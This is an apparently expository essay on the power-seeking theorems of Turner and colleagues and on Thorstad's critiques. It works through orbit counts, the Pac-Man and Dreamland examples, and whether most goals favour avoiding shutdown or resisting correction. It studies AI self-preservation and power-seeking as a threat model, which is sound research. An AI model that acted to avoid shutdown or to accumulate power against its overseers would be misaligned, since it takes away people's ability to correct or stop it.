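Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state t where the agent can stay forever. If the agent could instead stay forever in another state t′, then ending up somewhere other than t is average-optimal at least as often as ending up at t. If there is a third such state, the result is strict. The disjointness condition holds automatically because D contains every long-run option except t, leaving no options outside the two sets being compared.

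The proof needs only one swap, between the rewards of t and t′. Suppose t has a higher reward than the average reward of any other long-run option. After the swap, staying at t′ is better than staying at t, so t is no longer optimal. The swap therefore pairs each reward function that favours ending at t with one that favours ending elsewhere. In the eight-state environment, there are eight ways to put reward 1 on a single state. Four favour ending outside the dead end and one favours ending in it. The other three, with the reward on the start, u₀ or v₀, are ties because the agent cannot keep visiting those states.

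### From long-run options to shutdown

The corollary describes where an agent stays and doesn't restrict the states it visits on the way. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle forever in the centre of a room. Average-optimal robots tend not to idle in that exact spot, but they may pass through it any number of times.

A terminal state is different because an agent that enters it cannot leave, so an agent that ends up anywhere else must never have entered it. Since designers often represent shutdown as a terminal state, Turner and colleagues conclude that average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown in many such environments.

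The paper illustrates this with a position in Pac-Man where a ghost will kill the agent if the agent goes left. The rules of the game stay the same, but the reward function varies instead of being the usual score. Death leads to a terminal "game over" state that shows the final configuration of the board. Going left gives the agent only one such ending, while the other directions leave thousands of long-run options open. By the corollary, average-optimal policies tend not to go left, even though most of the reward functions look nothing like the game's score.

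The other endings can include later deaths, because game-over screens with different configurations are different states. An agent that wants to end on a particular screen may avoid the ghost now and let another ghost catch it later. The result therefore concerns avoiding immediate death and does not show that most goals favour surviving indefinitely.

Turner goes further in his dissertation, arguing that since most agent goals conflict with ours, "the agent would very probably resist correction". This adds a claim about which goals real agents will have. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad examines how far theorems like these bear on the risk from real AI systems.

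Structured environments often contain the similar sets of options that Theorem 6.13 requires. For example, if a robot can move freely around three similar rooms, its long-run options divide into three similar groups, one for each room. The theorem requires an exact copy, so irregular chance events can prevent it from applying. Turner and colleagues leave environments with "almost similar" sets to future work.

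### When seeking power is a detour

The theorem also does not determine which actions an agent takes to reach its destination. Appendix B of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* describes an environment in which the action that seeks more POWER is optimal less often. From s₁, going north leads to s₂ and going northeast leads to s₃. At s₂, the agent can stay forever or move on to s₃, where it can choose between two other places to stay.

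These are the two states from earlier whose POWER is 3/4 and 2/3 under independent uniform rewards as γ approaches 1. s₂ has the higher POWER, so going north seeks more POWER. However, going north is optimal only if s₂ is the best of the three places, which has probability 1/3. If either of the other two is best, going northeast is optimal, so that action has optimality probability 2/3.

Much of the POWER of s₂ comes from the route to s₃, but an agent at s₁ can already go to s₃ directly. For two thirds of goals, s₂ is a detour that makes the agent reach its destination one step late and spend that step in a state with lower reward.

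Turner and colleagues describe this as a difference between a mean and something more like a median. POWER averages how well the agent can do, whereas optimality probability depends only on how often an action is best. At γ = 0.99, going north gains the agent about 0.25 per step on average when s₂ is the best place. When another place is best, the agent loses only about 0.004 per step by going north, because it can still move on to s₃. If the agent had to choose before learning its goal, it should go north, since the occasional large gain outweighs the frequent small loss. But if it already knows its goal, going northeast is better twice as often as going north.

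Proposition B.1 shows that, for a single distribution, seeking more POWER does not imply a higher optimality probability. Proposition B.4 extends this to orbit majorities. In this limit, s₂ never has less POWER than s₃, whatever the goal, so going north tends to seek more POWER in the orbit sense. But the uniform distribution is the only element of its orbit, and going north is less likely to be optimal under it, so that orbit has no majority in favor of going north. One state can therefore have at least as much POWER as another for every goal without necessarily being the one an agent should move to.

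Both reachability conditions of Proposition 6.9 hold here, since the agent never returns to s₁ and has only two actions there. But the copy condition fails. The long-run options at s₃ are also available from s₂, but the routes to them are longer, so the futures do not match step by step.

Discounting also affects which action is optimal. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward loses nothing by taking the detour, so going north is average-optimal for every goal. For any γ below 1, however close to 1, the extra step delays later rewards and so reduces their value, which makes going northeast better for most goals. Theorem 6.13 covers only average-optimal agents. Turner and colleagues leave to future work a general connection with agents whose discount rate is close to 1.

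Detours are not a problem when two actions lead to completely separate sets of long-run options, as at a fork in a road with no way back. If one set contains a copy of the other, the action leading to the larger set tends to be average-optimal (Theorem 6.13) and to seek more POWER (Proposition 6.12). Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions.

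An agent that only sought POWER would behave differently from an optimal one. An earlier version of the paper proves that at γ = 1, if the agent can stay where it is, no action gives a higher expected POWER than staying. The agent can already reach everything it could reach after moving, so moving adds no options and may remove some. But under most goals, an optimal agent will eventually give up its other options and settle where its reward is highest.

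### Power an agent can use

POWER assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy for every goal, which can give strange results. Someone buying a lottery ticket could follow a policy that picks the winning number, but it seems wrong to say that they have the power to win. Appendix C of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* gives an example in which this assumption changes the ranking of two states.

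The number of actions in the environment is 1 followed by ten billion zeros. From the start s₀, half the actions lead to a left-hand state and half to a right-hand state. At the left-hand state, half lead to s₁ and half to s₂. At the right-hand state, one action leads to s₃, one leads to s₄ and all the others lead to s₅.

The right-hand state offers three destinations and the left-hand state offers two, so the right-hand state ranks higher by orbit majority. But an agent that starts with no knowledge of the environment and learns by trying random actions in a simulator will soon find only s₁, s₂ and s₅. It has almost no chance of finding the single actions that lead to s₃ and s₄ in any reasonable time, so as far as it knows, only the left-hand state offers a choice.

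To measure what such an agent can achieve, Turner and colleagues introduce a function called pol. For each reward function and discount rate, pol gives the policy the agent would follow, which we can think of as the best policy it knows. They define a version of POWER that uses this policy's value instead of the optimal value. If pol always gives an optimal policy, this version equals ordinary POWER.

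The table gives this measure for independent uniform rewards in the limit as γ approaches 1. The column for s₀ follows the three stages of learning in the appendix, and the other two columns apply the same definition to the next states.

| What the agent can do | At s₀ | At the left-hand state | At the right-hand state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Reach s₁, s₂ and s₅ as it chooses | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
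| Reach all five destinations as it chooses | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

At the first stage, the goal doesn't affect what the agent does, so having more destinations doesn't help. The left-hand state is ahead at the second stage, and the right-hand state is ahead at the third.

The orbit count changes in the same way. When the rewards are all different, an optimal agent does better at the right-hand state in three fifths of the arrangements, because three of the five destinations are there and each is equally often the best. The partly informed agent does better at the left-hand state in two thirds of them, because it can choose between s₁ and s₂ there but knows how to reach only s₅ from the right-hand state. If it then learns the two rare actions, its usable power at the right-hand state rises from 1/2 to 3/4, although the environment has not changed.

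## Choosing the states, and what a verdict says about an actual agent

In that example, the ranking changed because the agent learned more about a fixed set of states. It can also change when we describe the same situation with a different set of states.

Suppose x in the working example is a room with three chairs, and an agent that arrives there sits down and stays forever. So far we have counted the whole room as one terminal state, but we could count each chair as its own, x₁, x₂ and x₃. An agent at B can then choose among three terminal states, while an agent at A still chooses between y and z. There are now seven states, and if their rewards all differ, B has more POWER in 3,024 of the 5,040 arrangements and A has more in 2,016. With one state for the whole room, A had more in 80 of the 120 arrangements and B had more in 40.

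The reversal holds for every orbit. Swapping y with x₁ and z with x₂ turns A's options into two of B's, so B ranks at least as high as A in each one. The table lists the verdicts for four descriptions of the room.

| How we describe the room | States in total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One terminal | 5 | A ranks above B |
| Two terminals, and the agent chooses | 6 | Each ranks at least as high as the other |
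| Three terminals, and the agent chooses | 7 | B ranks above A |
| Three terminals, and chance chooses | 7 | No verdict |

In the last row, the three versions of the room might differ only in the weather outside, with each equally likely. If one of the seven states has reward 1 and the rest have 0, B wins three to two, although its POWER is only 1/3 when it wins. If one state has reward 0 and the rest have 1, A wins three to zero. Recording a detail that the agent can't control can therefore remove a verdict.

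Unanimous dominance is less sensitive than an orbit majority to how we describe the states. Either merging or splitting terminal states can remove an orbit majority, but only splitting can break dominance. If A dominates B and we merge some terminal states, A still dominates B, because we had already checked the goals that treat the merged states alike. For an example of splitting, suppose A leads to x or y and B leads only to x. If we split x according to where the agent came from, B leads only to a terminal state that can't be reached from A, so A no longer dominates B.

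### Dreamland

In 2026, Thorstad used a similar reversal against the argument that most goals favour avoiding shutdown. He took the earlier eight-state environment, with a room on the left, a room on the right and a dead end for shutdown, and replaced the dead end with a network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two of its states in one step but can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

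If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. Entering Dreamland is then optimal at least as often as going left, and at least as often as going right, at every discount rate. By the reasoning that led from dead ends to shutdown avoidance, agents would tend to enter Dreamland and stay there.

Dreamland doesn't need to be large. Three states are enough to match either room, if the agent can also stay where it is. With five states, Dreamland beats the two rooms combined for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward. The agent's long-run options in the rooms use only four states, u₁, u₂, v₁ and v₂. Swapping each of these with a different Dreamland state copies all of those options into Dreamland and leaves one Dreamland state over. If one of the twelve states has reward 1 and the rest have 0, Dreamland is best in five cases, a room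 is best in four, and the other three are ties.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for defenders of the theory. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, designers could easily remove the danger by teaching agents about Dreamland. He argues that a threat so easily fixed does not show a serious existential risk. Defenders can instead say that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike and would value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer. But if such an agent would treat Dreamland much as it treats a single shutdown state, then we can learn little about whether it will avoid shutdown from the number of states we use to represent shutdown.

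Few people would take the first option as a practical safety plan. Adding sheep-counting states gives an agent more things it could value, but an agent that wants to run a factory gains nothing from them. Most goals in the orbit lead the agent to Dreamland only because the orbit includes goals that put their highest rewards on particular ways of counting sheep. The second option therefore matters more, and it raises the question of which differences between states should count.

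### Who decides what counts as a state?

Critics were already raising this problem in 2021, asking why "game over" in Pac-Man should count as one state when we could imagine an astronomical number of slightly different ones. Turner replied that we are not free to choose, because the agent's design determines which inputs its policy receives and which actions it can take, and these determine the MDP together with the workings of the environment. If the agent sees a single game-over screen, then treating that screen as a trillion states misdescribes the agent.

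This reply answers the example of the chairs if the agent's sensors can't tell them apart. But if we fit a sharper camera, the chairs become separate states and the ranking of A and B reverses, even if neither the designers nor the agent has any interest in chairs. The reply also doesn't help with Dreamland, because its designers would build a new environment rather than redescribe an old one, and the agent could tell its states apart.

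Another version of the objection adds a record of the agent's past actions to the state. Suppose every state has two buttons. At B, both buttons lead to the room x, but the state now records which one the agent pressed. B's single terminal state becomes two, so A and B rank equally. If there are no chance events and the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, a complete record makes all states at a given step rank equally, because every state offers the same number of choices and no two sequences of presses lead to the same state. Even an agent locked in a box has as many possible futures as a free one, provided the record includes button presses that have no other effect.

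We could object that no ordinary recording device works this way, since a security camera doesn't record the choices of a robot that no longer exists. Even so, the example shows why the count changes. Once the state includes the record, most goals in an orbit assign different rewards to different sequences of presses, including sequences that change only the record. People rarely want an agent to have such goals. If we exclude them, the two versions of x always have the same reward, so the agent gains nothing by choosing between them.

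### Requiring similar states to have similar rewards

The proofs depend on being able to exchange any state with any other. Requiring states that differ only trivially to have the same reward rules out many of these exchanges, even though the requirement seems natural.

A and B have no verdict in the seven-state example if we allow only goals that give the three chairs the same reward. When each chair has reward 4 and the other four states have 3, 2, 1 and 0, the full orbit has 840 members. Only 24 are allowed, because 4 is the only reward that occurs three times and so has to stay on the chairs. B is ahead in all 24. The swap that originally showed A's advantage can't be used here, because it would move one 4 from a chair to y and leave the chairs with unequal rewards. When the chairs have reward 0 and the others have 1, 2, 3 and 4, A is ahead in all 24 allowed members.

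We can restore the original result by moving rewards between groups of states instead of single states. If the three chairs form one group and every other state forms its own, there are five groups, and A is ahead by 80 to 40 again. But we now have to choose the groups before counting, and that choice determines which state wins.

The same applies to shutdown. If we treat all of Dreamland as one group, it counts as a single terminal state, and most rearrangements again favour avoiding it. So we can take Thorstad's second option and still keep a counting argument. The size of the majority depends on how finely we divide everything else. If an agent that avoids shutdown can settle in any of a hundred groups of outcomes, and all rewards differ, rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown by a hundred to one. If we describe the world only as "on" or "off", the result is a tie.

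To prefer the hundred groups, we need a reason to think that the agent's goal distinguishes between many outcomes outside Dreamland but few inside it. This is plausible for systems that people build to affect the outside world, but it is an assumption about the content of goals and doesn't follow from the environment's symmetries alone.

Requiring the rewards to be similar instead of equal doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose that with probability p, all three chairs share one reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Otherwise, each chair has its own independent reward, as y and z always do. B's POWER is then 3/4 − p/4 and A's is 2/3, so A is ahead if p is above 1/3. To rank A and B, we have to estimate how closely the chairs' rewards are related. Counting over the orbit of this distribution doesn't help, because most distributions in the orbit link the rewards of three states that are not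 all chairs.

### An agent has only one set of values

Even if everyone agrees on the states, an agent acts only on its own goal, which is one of many in an orbit. Thorstad calls talk of how an agent would behave under permuted values "motivationally inert". In his example, an agent in the eight-state environment assigns a reward of 3 to shutdown, 2 to each of u₁ and u₂, 1 to each of v₁ and v₂, and 0 to everything else. This agent shuts itself down. If we swap the 3 with one of the 1s, it goes right, and if we swap the 3 with one of the 2s, it may go left.

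These rewards can be arranged in 1,680 ways. For an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, shutdown is the unique best outcome in 321 of them, something else is better in 1,210, and shutdown ties for best in the remaining 149. Thorstad's agent has one of the 321, and the other 1,359 have no effect on what it does.

Thorstad's version of the theory differs from the original in a few details that don't affect this objection. His formula for ≥most requires one count to be strictly greater than the other, while Definition 6.5 allows them to be equal. Read literally, his formula holds for no pair of states, because both counts are zero when every state has the same reward. But he describes the relation in words as "at least as many", which agrees with the original, so the strict inequality looks like a slip. He also limits the definition to beliefs that give positive probability to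 finitely many reward functions, whereas the original comparison of POWER covers all bounded distributions.

A larger difference concerns shutdown. Thorstad concludes that going left is optimal at least as often as shutting down at every discount rate. The theorem he uses requires a step-by-step copy, and there isn't one here because an agent that goes left has to pass through u₀, where it cannot stay, while an agent that shuts down reaches its final state immediately. Suppose one state has reward 0 and the other seven have 1. At any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, shutting down is better than going left for two placements of the 0 (u₀ and u₁) and worse for only one (shutdown). *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* bases its claim about shutdown on Corollary 6.14, which ignores early steps and compares shutdown with all the alternatives together.

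### Could the agent easily have had other values?

Thorstad considers what he thinks is the most natural way to connect the count with behaviour. If most rearrangements of an agent's values would make it avoid shutdown, perhaps an agent that accepts shutdown does so only by luck. Slightly different training could have given it one of the other arrangements, so if we train many such agents, we should expect many of them to avoid shutdown.

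He rejects this with an example about people. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives someone who prefers robbery, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have become that person, even with different parents and a different upbringing. If he also values blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500, helping has the highest value in only 6 of the 24 arrangements. With a thousand possible crimes, the arrangements that rank a crime highest would outnumber those that rank helping highest by a thousand to one, but he would be no more likely to commit any of them.

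The example shows that a large orbit majority can coexist with a negligible probability. It doesn't show that training an AI system is as reliable as raising a person. We find the robbery case convincing because we already know a lot about how people acquire values. For an artificial agent, we would need similar knowledge about its training.

Even with the same environment and orbit, whether another goal is "nearby" also depends on the kind of error we expect. Suppose training can shift each reward in Thorstad's eight-state example by less than 1/2. Shutdown's reward is 1 higher than every other state's, so no combination of these errors can change the agent's choice. Suppose instead that training can exchange the rewards of two states. Of the 28 possible exchanges, the 7 that involve shutdown all make an agent that maximizes long-run average reward avoid shutdown, and the other 21 make no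 difference.

We might expect training to favour simple goals, so it matters how much more complicated a permuted goal is than the original. We can describe a permuted goal by taking the original and adding an instruction to swap certain states before looking up their rewards. This instruction is short if it swaps only two states. In a large environment, it may have to match thousands of states in one region with thousands in another, so its length depends on how easy the correspondence is to describe.

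Turner and colleagues acknowledge much of this gap. They write that without prior information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power when their conditions hold. But they note that we do have prior information, since AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They suggest it may still be hard to find a member of the orbit that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking, but don't prove this. They also caution that their results don't mathematically prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, because many real tasks are only partly observable and learned policies are rarely optimal.

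In his 2024 working paper, Thorstad calls the lack of assumptions about designers "designer neutrality". He argues that we want to know what will happen given the choices human designers will make. A theorem that leaves those choices out can show at most that designers need to use some judgment. The claim that choosing a good reward function will be difficult needs a separate argument.

### How much power, and over whom?

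Thorstad also distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Pursuing some power is also different from pursuing enough to disempower humanity permanently. Most people want to be paid, but few would rob a bank and very few want to rule the world.

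An optimal policy takes all of an agent's values into account if the reward function includes them. If robbery has a large enough negative reward, the optimal policy avoids it however useful the money would be. The bank example is therefore consistent with the theorems, but it is a reason to doubt that a typical member of an orbit resembles the values of an agent we would actually build, because permuting rewards separates the penalty for robbery from the act of robbing.

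The theorems also don't cover how an agent that keeps its options open affects anyone else. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when the discount rate is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but they say they don't yet formally understand whether policies that seek POWER tend to disempower others. Thorstad, following Gallow, points out that preserving options may even count against disempowering humans, because doing so would leave fewer agents to interact with. This argument depends on whether the agent values such interactions, but it shows that having more options need not mean leaving other people with fewer.

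### From reward functions to trained agents

So far we have treated a reward function as the agent's goal. Turner challenged this in a 2023 warning about his own results. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm usually uses rewards to calculate how to adjust a network's parameters. The trained network doesn't have to represent the reward function or try to maximise it. If we permute the rewards and train again, the new agent's goals may not be the corresponding permutation of the old agent's goals.

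In 2024, Thorstad similarly distinguished the function that training rewards an agent for optimising from whatever functions the agent learns to optimise internally. He used this distinction to argue that models from simple reinforcement learning are too crude for agents supposedly intelligent enough to overpower humanity. He and Turner therefore agree that a count over reward functions doesn't directly describe a trained system, although Turner makes the point to direct attention to other ways of studying the risk.

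One response is to drop the assumption of optimal behaviour, as Turner and Tadepalli had already done in 2022. But someone still has to show that a particular training process is retargetable in the relevant way.

In 2023, Krakovna and Kramar tried to fill part of this gap by permuting only the rewards of states that the agent never visited in training. This partly answers the robbery example. If someone has often had the chance to rob people and has always helped them instead, values that make robbery the better choice in those situations are excluded because they contradict the person's past behaviour. It remains uncertain how the person would behave in situations unlike any they have faced.

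There is evidence that agents can learn a goal that fits their training but fails elsewhere. Thorstad cites an agent that learned to open chests with keys and also came to value the keys themselves. In an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Both goals had worked in training, which supports Krakovna and Kramar's decision to consider a set of possible goals. But the agent's mistake was closely related to its task. If training drew a goal uniformly from all those compatible with the agent's past behaviour, we might expect the agent to value some unrelated object instead.

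Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer and less extreme as systems train on a broader range of situations. To illustrate how well current systems understand human aims, he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal is some evidence that the model recognises the relevant moral reasons, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do if it could act. In his 2024 paper, Thorstad treats moral understanding and moral motivation as separate questions.

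Later philosophical work on random agents still lacks an account of training. Tarsney's 2025 results don't model how an agent acquires its utility function. Thorstad notes that the 2021 model leaves out value learning and the training environment.

Restricting the count to untrained states also makes the choice of states more important. In the working example, if training never reached x, y or z, we can rearrange their three rewards freely, and A keeps its two-to-one majority as long as the rewards differ. If training did reach x, its reward must stay fixed, so we can only exchange the rewards of y and z, which never changes whether A or B is better. If training never reached the room but we count its three chairs separately, there are five untrained terminal states and 120 arrangements of their rewards, of which B wins 72 and A wins 48.
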